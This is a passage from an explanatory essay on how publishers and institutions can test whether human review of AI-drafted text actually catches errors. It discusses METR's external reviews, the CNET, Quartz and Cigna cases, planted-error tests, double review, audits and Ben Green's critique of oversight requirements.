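The pilot gave readers less information. A company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether one left because it disliked the findings. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, but it prefers the pilot to earlier arrangements in which it had to submit certain reports to companies for approval.

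METR also reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated AI research. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) draws partly on evidence from METR's earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage report. That evidence included five passages Anthropic had cut from the sabotage report's public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published both the original and updated reviews of the February report, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see how its assessment changed.

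Asking questions can also reveal what a report omits. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page safety document for GPT-5.6 doesn't mention this.

METR could criticise Anthropic's reports in public, but nothing suggests it could stop Anthropic from publishing them. A company that wants an outside review to work as a gate would have to let the reviewer block publication, or agree to print unresolved objections in the report.

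### How AI companies review their own AI-drafted work

There is little evidence on how AI companies review text drafted by their own models. In 2025, Anthropic ran a small public experiment with a blog called "Claude Explains". Claude drafted the posts, and human experts and editors then reworked them, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s new AI-written blog is more of a technical treat*. Futurism reports that Anthropic removed the blog after a few weeks without explanation.

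An Anthropic spokesperson called the blog a demonstration of how human expertise and AI can work together, but that description leaves out what the experts checked. Most posts seem to have been about coding, so an editor could have tested many of the claims by running the code, though it is unclear whether anyone did. Mousicos (2025), in *Anthropic Discontinues Blog from AI Chatbot Claude*, reports complaints that readers could not tell who was writing the posts. Anthropic gave no reason for closing the blog, so the closure isn't evidence of errors.

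OpenAI came closer to a sign-off in August 2026, when it published ten mathematical results, each with a computer-checked formal proof. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the model generated the arguments, that OpenAI helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and that OpenAI accepts responsibility for their correctness. A full sign-off would also name the person who compared each formal statement with the text.

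## Testing whether the gate catches errors

A publisher can give a reviewer a source file, good instructions, enough time and the power to refuse, and still not know how many errors the reviewer misses. The most direct way to find out is to put known errors into drafts and count how many the reviewer catches. Some gates are so plainly broken that they don't need a test, and an outsider can spot them by comparing the number of texts a person reviews with the hours available.

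### Dividing the hours by the output

*Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) reports that the business news site Quartz ran at least 52 articles under the byline of one reporter, Cris Tolomia, on 8 October 2026. They covered subjects including dog breeds, drug research and cybersecurity, and the site's AI-assisted articles are mostly rewrites from other sources. Quartz claims human editorial oversight, but 52 articles in an eight-hour day leave just over nine minutes to write and check each one.

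Waugh estimates that Tolomia produces about 20,000 words a day. The flood-wall draft has one claim for every 30 words, so 20,000 words at that density would contain about 670. Checking them at two minutes each, roughly the rate in the earlier time budget, would take 22 hours.

Someone may still have checked the articles. Tolomia's working hours are unknown, and other people may review the articles or write under the same byline. A short rewrite may also contain fewer claims than an explainer on a government report. But even a sixteen-hour day would leave only about 18 minutes per article, so a full check would need several other people, and readers can reasonably ask Quartz who they are.

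Counting each byline's weekly stories works on other sites too. Tobitt reports that Futurism, a technology news site, found bylines at Brown Brothers Media that appeared to belong to real people but ran on an implausible number of stories a week, with continuity errors between stories.

The most extreme figures come from health insurance. In many American states, one of the insurer's doctors must review a claim before the insurer refuses to pay it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, used software to compare each patient's diagnosis with a list of approved tests and procedures and flag any mismatch. Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal records, they refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average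 of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

One Cigna doctor refused 121,000 requests in the first two months of 2022. If she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each, so someone who had seen only the totals could have worked out that something was wrong.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could refuse requests without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. But former Cigna doctors described signing in bulk, and so did Alan Muney, the executive whose team created the system. He defended it as an efficient way to refuse payments that Cigna had a right to refuse.

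Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many of these cases they had handled. The scorecard measured the gate's speed, so a doctor who opened the files would have looked like the worst performer.

### What CNET's fact-checking claim was worth

Dividing hours by output identifies only reviewers who had too little time to do the work. When the numbers are plausible, publishers usually state that somebody checked the text. For example, CNET, an American technology site, began publishing AI-written explainers on personal finance in late 2022, and its author page told readers that an editor had fact-checked them.

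In January 2023, CNET corrected one of the explainers only after Futurism told it about errors, Gizmodo reports. The article, on compound interest, had said that a $10,000 deposit at 3% would earn $10,300 in its first year, when it would actually earn $300. The correction was 163 words long, and CNET told Vice that it was reviewing all its AI-assisted articles because "humans make mistakes, too".

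That review turned up far more errors, and CNET corrected 41 of the 77 articles in the trial, according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*. In a statement quoted by CBS News, CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, said that a small number needed substantial correction and that others had minor problems, such as transposed numbers and incomplete company names. The share of articles with a serious error was therefore lower than 41 in 77.

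Poynter (2023), a journalism institute, commented that the fact-checking had to be much more thorough than it was, "if indeed it happened". An outsider can't tell whether CNET's editors checked the articles badly or edited them for sense and called it fact-checking. But the newsroom was able to find the errors, since its own staff found dozens of them after a complaint prompted them to look. An editor could have caught the compound-interest mistake by redoing the calculation, without consulting a source.

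### What the usual indicators measure

Managers can see more than outsiders can, because publishing software can record how long a reviewer had a draft open, which sources they clicked on and how often they changed or rejected something. These data are easy to collect, so managers tend to use them as a measure of quality.

| Indicator | How it misleads | How a reviewer could game it |
|---|---|---|
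| Minutes per draft | A long review may be slow reading with no checking | Leave the draft open over lunch |
| Sources opened | Opening a 180-page report doesn't mean reading page 31 | Click every link, then approve |
| Share of drafts changed | Most changes may be to style | Alter a few commas |
| Share of drafts rejected | A low rate may mean good drafts | Reject some sound drafts for trivial reasons |
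| Corrections after publication | Nobody corrects an error that nobody reports | Discourage complaints, or fix pages silently |

Review time is the indicator that managers are most likely to misread, because they take a short review as a good one. Lijo imagines two analysts who get the same AI-drafted brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One compares it with the companies' filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. A manager who looks only at review time will conclude that the second analyst saved more time, although someone else will now have to deal with the two wrong figures. Rewarding long reviews doesn't solve the problem, because an analyst could spend 34 minutes on the draft without checking any figures.

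A reviewer's rejection rate doesn't reliably show how well they catch errors. A reviewer who rejects 2% of drafts may have careful writers or may not be checking, and one who rejects 30% may be good at finding errors or may be rejecting drafts over matters of style. In 1998 Callaham, of the University of California, San Francisco, published a study of this question that covered 395 reviewers at a journal and 4,161 of their reviews. Of these reviewers, 124 had also reviewed a fictitious manuscript containing deliberate flaws, which gave a direct measure of their ability to find errors. How often a reviewer recommended acceptance and how often the journal's editors agreed with them were both poor guides to how many of the flaws they reported.

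Editors' ratings of the reviews were a better guide. The editors had scored each review from 1 to 5, and reviewers with high average scores reported twice as many flaws as those with low ones. The correlation was 0.53, where 1 is a perfect match, so the scores left most of the difference between reviewers unexplained. A manager will probably learn more from an hour spent reading ten of a reviewer's written findings than from a month of rejection rates.

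Corrections and complaints at least concern the published text, but the people who complain are a small and unusual group. In a follow-up article, ProPublica quotes figures for Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which cover older Americans. Patients appealed about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure in advance, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. So of every 100 refusals, about 16 were reversed and 80 were never challenged. Nobody knows how many of those 80 were also wrong. The error rate may be lower than among the appealed refusals, since patients with a strong case have more reason to appeal. These figures don't cover the batch refusals described above, for which Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

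A publisher that hears of three errors a month is in the same position. Readers complain about the errors they notice and care about, and few will look up a quotation from a psychology book.

The indicators are still worth a quick check because extreme values, such as a reviewer opening no sources, can show that a gate is failing, though good values don't show that it works.

### Planting errors

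Planted errors give the detection rate directly, because the publisher knows how many it put in. A test might run as follows:

1. An editor who won't review the drafts chooses ten of them from the ordinary queue and locks a clean copy of each. The test copies go out for review under their own version numbers.
2. The editor puts two errors into each test copy. They should resemble errors that AI drafts really contain, such as an altered figure, a reworded quotation, or a cause that the source doesn't support. If the claim also appears in the source file, the editor changes it there too, but leaves the supporting passage alone. None of the errors should accuse a real person of anything, in case a copy leaks.
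3. The editor lists the original words, the new words and the passage that exposes each error. A colleague checks this list, since a "planted error" that happens to be true would spoil the score.
4. The reviewer gets the test copies among their normal work, with the normal deadline. Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not when.
5. The editor compares the reviewer's findings with the list. A finding counts only if it identifies what is wrong. The editor also counts objections to sound claims, because a reviewer who objects to everything will "find" every planted error.
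6. The editor shows the reviewer the results and carries over any real errors they found to the clean copy. The reviewer then checks the restored passages and signs off that copy.

The main danger of testing with planted errors is that one gets published. The publishing system should therefore block every test copy by its fingerprint, even if somebody has approved it, and a second person should search the final page for the planted wording. The article has to wait if the results aren't ready by the deadline, so testing on urgent news is a bad idea.

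Testing with texts that will never be published is safer. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes a training trial for young doctors that used five papers published in the journal *Neurology* between 2004 and 2007. With permission from the journal and the papers' authors, the researchers put ten errors into each paper and kept a full list of them. They chose old papers so that the trainees would be unlikely to have read them. A newsroom can do the same with abandoned drafts or its own old articles, though a reviewer who searches for an old article online will find the correct version.

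Suppose the flood-wall reviewer goes through ten test copies with 20 planted errors between them, and gets these results:

| Planted error | Number | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Altered figure | 6 | 6 |
| Reworded quotation | 5 | 5 |
| Claim that goes further than its source | 6 | 2 |
| Omission | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **20** | **14** |

A reviewer who finds 14 of 20 planted errors has a detection rate of 70%. With only 20 errors, luck affects the result a lot, and the 95% interval (by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions) runs from about 48% to 85%. Another reviewer who found 11 would have an interval of 34% to 74%, so the publisher couldn't say with any confidence which of the two was better. With 100 planted errors and the same 70% rate, the interval would narrow to between 60% and 78%. A publisher can reach 100 by planting a few errors every week and adding up the results.

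The reviewer also found six real errors in the ten drafts. If they find 70% of real errors as well, the drafts contained about 6 ÷ 0.7 = 8.6, so the reviewer probably missed two or three. At a detection rate of 85%, they would have missed about one, and at 48%, six or seven.

This estimate assumes that the real errors were as hard to find as the planted ones. The table shows that the reviewer caught every altered figure and reworded quotation but only a third of the claims that went further than their sources. If all six real errors the reviewer found were of that last kind, the estimate would be 6 ÷ ⅓ = 18 in total, with 12 missed. Planting only altered figures, which are the easiest errors to invent, would have produced a score of 100% and made the review seem more reliable than it was.

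The breakdown by type is therefore more useful than the overall rate. This reviewer needs to spend less time on figures, where they miss no errors, and more time reading the passages behind claims about causes and legal rules. They may also need a second reader to check for omissions.

Planting too many errors will also inflate the reviewer's score, because people find errors more easily when errors are common (the low-prevalence effect). Two per draft is already a lot if the real drafts are good. Reviewers who suspect that managers will use a bad score against them will soon learn to recognise the style of the person planting the errors. It is better to treat the score as a measure of the gate, including the source file and the time allowed, at least until there are enough results to judge a person fairly.

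### What peer reviewers missed

For decades, medical journals have tested their own reviewers by sending them papers with deliberate errors. The results of three such experiments are discouraging.

| Experiment | Planted errors | Reviewers | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues, 1998 | 10 major, 13 minor | 262 received the paper | About a third of the major errors |
| Godlee and colleagues, 1998 | 8 | 221 replied, of 420 | 2 on average |
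| Schroter and colleagues, 2008 | 9 major, 5 minor in each of three papers | 607 | 2.6 to 3.0 of the major errors |

William Baxt and his colleagues sent reviewers at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* a fake drug trial whose results did not support its conclusions. About two-thirds of those who replied did not notice the mismatch. Fiona Godlee and her colleagues added eight errors to a real paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish. No reviewer found more than five, and 16% found none. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no difference to the number found, so requiring a sign-off at a review gate may not be enough to make reviewers find errors.

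The largest of the three experiments also tested whether training helps reviewers catch errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, randomly assigned *BMJ* reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training. All reviewed the same three papers. They found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The training had only a slight effect.

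These figures may understate what the reviewers noticed. In Times Higher Education, someone who reviewed one of the *BMJ*'s test papers described listing three fatal flaws and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list, which they never requested. Many busy reviewers would also stop there, since a fourth fatal flaw makes no difference to the decision.

But early stopping can't explain all the missed errors. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who didn't reject a paper reported fewer errors than those who did. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, in which researchers don't assign patients to treatments fairly. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of the rest. Reviewers willing to let a paper through had no reason to keep quiet about a flaw like that. Publishers should worry about these reviewers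 most, because the errors they miss get published.

A detection rate of about a third doesn't carry over directly to a newsroom. Peer reviewers are usually unpaid, and they had to judge whether a study's methods were sound, which is harder than comparing a quotation with a recording. But they could find the errors in the manuscript itself, whereas most errors in an AI-assisted article can't be detected without the source. It would be rash to assume that an untested editor does much better. A publisher running its own test should tell reviewers to list every error they find, even after they have found enough to reject the draft.

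### Having two people review the same draft

Planted errors measure only how well a reviewer finds the mistakes that somebody thought to plant. Double review uses the draft's real errors. Two people review the same draft independently, and the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them and checking how many in the next catch are marked.

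Suppose one reviewer finds eight errors, another finds six, and four errors appear on both lists. The second reviewer found four of the first reviewer's eight, so they seem to find about half of what is there. If their six errors are half of the total, the total is 12. In general:

**estimated total = (errors found by A × errors found by B) ÷ errors found by both**

If one reviewer finds 8 errors, another finds 6, and 4 of those are the same, the estimated total is 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12. Together they found 8 + 6 − 4 = 10 errors, so about two remain. Somebody has to confirm that the findings are real errors before doing this calculation, since false alarms would distort it.

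The method assumes that an error one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other to find, which is rarely true. Suppose the draft also leaves out six important facts, and neither reviewer notices because both read line by line. The lists would still have eight errors on one, six on the other and four on both, so the formula would still give 12. The true total would be 18, with eight errors left instead of two. Shared blind spots always push the estimate down, because errors that neither reviewer can see don't appear on either list.

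Two editors from the same newsroom, with the same training and the same source file, will miss many of the same errors. A misleading passage that the writer copied into that file will mislead them both. Talking to each other makes the problem worse because it increases the overlap between their findings without adding to what they found independently. The publisher can reduce this effect by choosing people who work differently, such as a subject specialist and a generalist who starts from the sources.

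The formula can also overestimate the number of errors. If one reviewer concentrates on figures and the other on quotations, they will find few of the same errors. Had the two lists shared only one error, the formula would have given 8 × 6 ÷ 1 = 48, which is more than the number of claims in the flood-wall draft. A small overlap makes the estimate unstable, whatever the cause. With three shared errors instead of four, the estimate rises from 12 to 16.

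So an estimate from one draft is only a rough guide, and pooling the results of several makes sense. Before using the formula, a publisher can check whether each reviewer found errors that the other missed. If two careful reviewers both did, one reviewer is not enough for that kind of text. Double review costs twice as much, so a publisher might use it on one draft in ten, and on every draft that makes a serious accusation.

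### Auditing articles after publication

To audit the gate, the publisher draws articles at random from everything it has published, and someone who had no part in them checks every claim against sources they find themselves. This shows which errors reached readers, while planted errors and double review test the gate when reviewers may know they are being watched.

If an audit covers only a sample of articles, the sample has to be random. CNET's audit started with a complaint, but it covered all 77 articles, so its result describes the whole trial. Auditing only the articles that readers complained about would have made the error rate look higher than it was, and auditing only the most popular ones might have made it look lower, if editors take more care with those.

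An audit can also find no errors even when the publisher regularly makes them. Suppose the auditor checks 60 articles and finds no errors. If 5% of all the publisher's articles contained an error, the chance of drawing 60 clean ones would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or 4.6%. That is unlikely, but it doesn't rule out an error rate near 5%. The usual shortcut for estimating the highest plausible error rate after a clean audit is to divide three by the number of articles checked, which gives 3 ÷ 60 = 5%. A site that publishes 1,000 articles a month could therefore pass this audit while publishing almost 50 with errors.

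The calculation also assumes that the auditor misses nothing. If the auditor catches only 70% of the articles that contain an error, the upper limit rises to about 7%. A publisher can plant errors to test its auditor also.

Checking one random article a week, as Der Spiegel's inquiry proposed, would take nearly 14 months to cover 60 articles, and by then the newsroom may have changed its AI tool twice. A weekly check can still find serious problems and keep staff alert, but establishing that errors are rare requires checking a larger batch in a short period.

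An audit is most informative when it includes articles written without AI. Lijo recommends auditing assisted and unassisted work in the same way, without telling the auditor which is which. The results can then show whether the AI is worth using. Suppose it saves 18 minutes per article, but the audit finds three more errors per hundred AI-assisted articles than per hundred others. Over a hundred articles, the AI saves 1,800 minutes and three more errors escape, so it saves time overall only if dealing with each extra error takes less than 600 minutes on average. An editor can judge whether that is plausible for a wrong street name or a false accusation. But a gap of three in a hundred could easily be chance if the audit covered only a hundred articles of each kind.

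The publisher has to correct any errors the audit finds, and should also trace each one back to the review. The reviewer missed the error if the sign-off record lists the claim as checked. If the claim is listed as unchecked, the reviewer did their job and somebody chose to publish anyway.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks that requiring human review can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee software used in government decisions, and he argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. The requirement then, he says, makes a faulty system seem more trustworthy than it is and shifts blame from those who chose the system to the reviewer. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight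 works before they adopt the system, and to submit that evidence for public approval.

Cigna looks like a case of what he fears. The law in many states required a doctor's review, and the company met this requirement with a system that supplied a doctor's signature. Refusing 300,000 payments based on software alone would have been much harder. A former Cigna executive told ProPublica that some colleagues thought the arrangement might be in a legal grey zone, but that the legal department had approved it. Something similar may have happened at CNET, where Vice thought the site's statement about human mistakes unfairly shifted blame to the editor.

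An imperfect gate is worth having, mostly because of the number of errors it stops. Suppose a newsroom publishes three AI-assisted drafts a day, each with four bad claims. Without review, all 12 go out. A reviewer who catches 70% of them lets through three or four, and one who catches only 30%, as the *BMJ*'s reviewers did, still stops about four. No gate has ever been perfect, with or without AI, so waiting for a perfect one would mean letting through errors that an imperfect one would stop.

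But the arithmetic holds only if the newsroom still publishes three drafts a day. If having a reviewer reassures the editors so much that they publish twelve, the drafts contain 48 bad claims, and a 70% detection rate lets through about 14. That is more than readers got from three drafts with no review. The real number would be higher, because no reviewer could keep catching 70% with a quarter of the time per draft. The gate catches errors, but the confidence it creates can lead editors to add more than it catches, which is Green's objection in a form a publisher can measure.

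Green was writing about governments, which make decisions about people who can't opt out. An explainer on flood walls matters less, and its publisher can correct it. That weakens the case for public approval but not the demand for evidence, which is easier for a publisher to meet. A publisher can run fifty AI drafts with planted errors through its reviewers and publish none of them, whereas an agency may struggle to test its oversight without experimenting on real people. A publisher should run this test before it uses AI for anything that could damage someone's health or reputation. For routine articles, it seems reasonable to start with an untested gate, as long as the publisher doesn't increase its output until it has the first results.

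### Telling a working gate from a formality

The first three checks below are open to any reader, and the others need a manager's access.

| What to do | Working gate | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the reviewer's hours by the texts approved | Enough minutes to check the claims | A few minutes, or seconds |
| Look up three quotations in the works cited | The words are there | The words are missing, or the work is |
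| Ask what the reviewer compared the text with | Recordings, documents and datasets | "All content is reviewed by our editors" |
| Read ten written findings | Details that come from the sources, and some claims marked as unchecked | "OK" throughout |
| Ask for the last text the reviewer stopped | An example, and the claim that caused it | Nobody can remember one |
| Plant 20 errors over several weeks | A known detection rate for each kind of error, and few false alarms | Nobody has ever tested it, or nothing changed after a bad result |
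| Audit a random batch of published articles | Errors lead to corrections and to changes in the review | The publisher counts only complaints |
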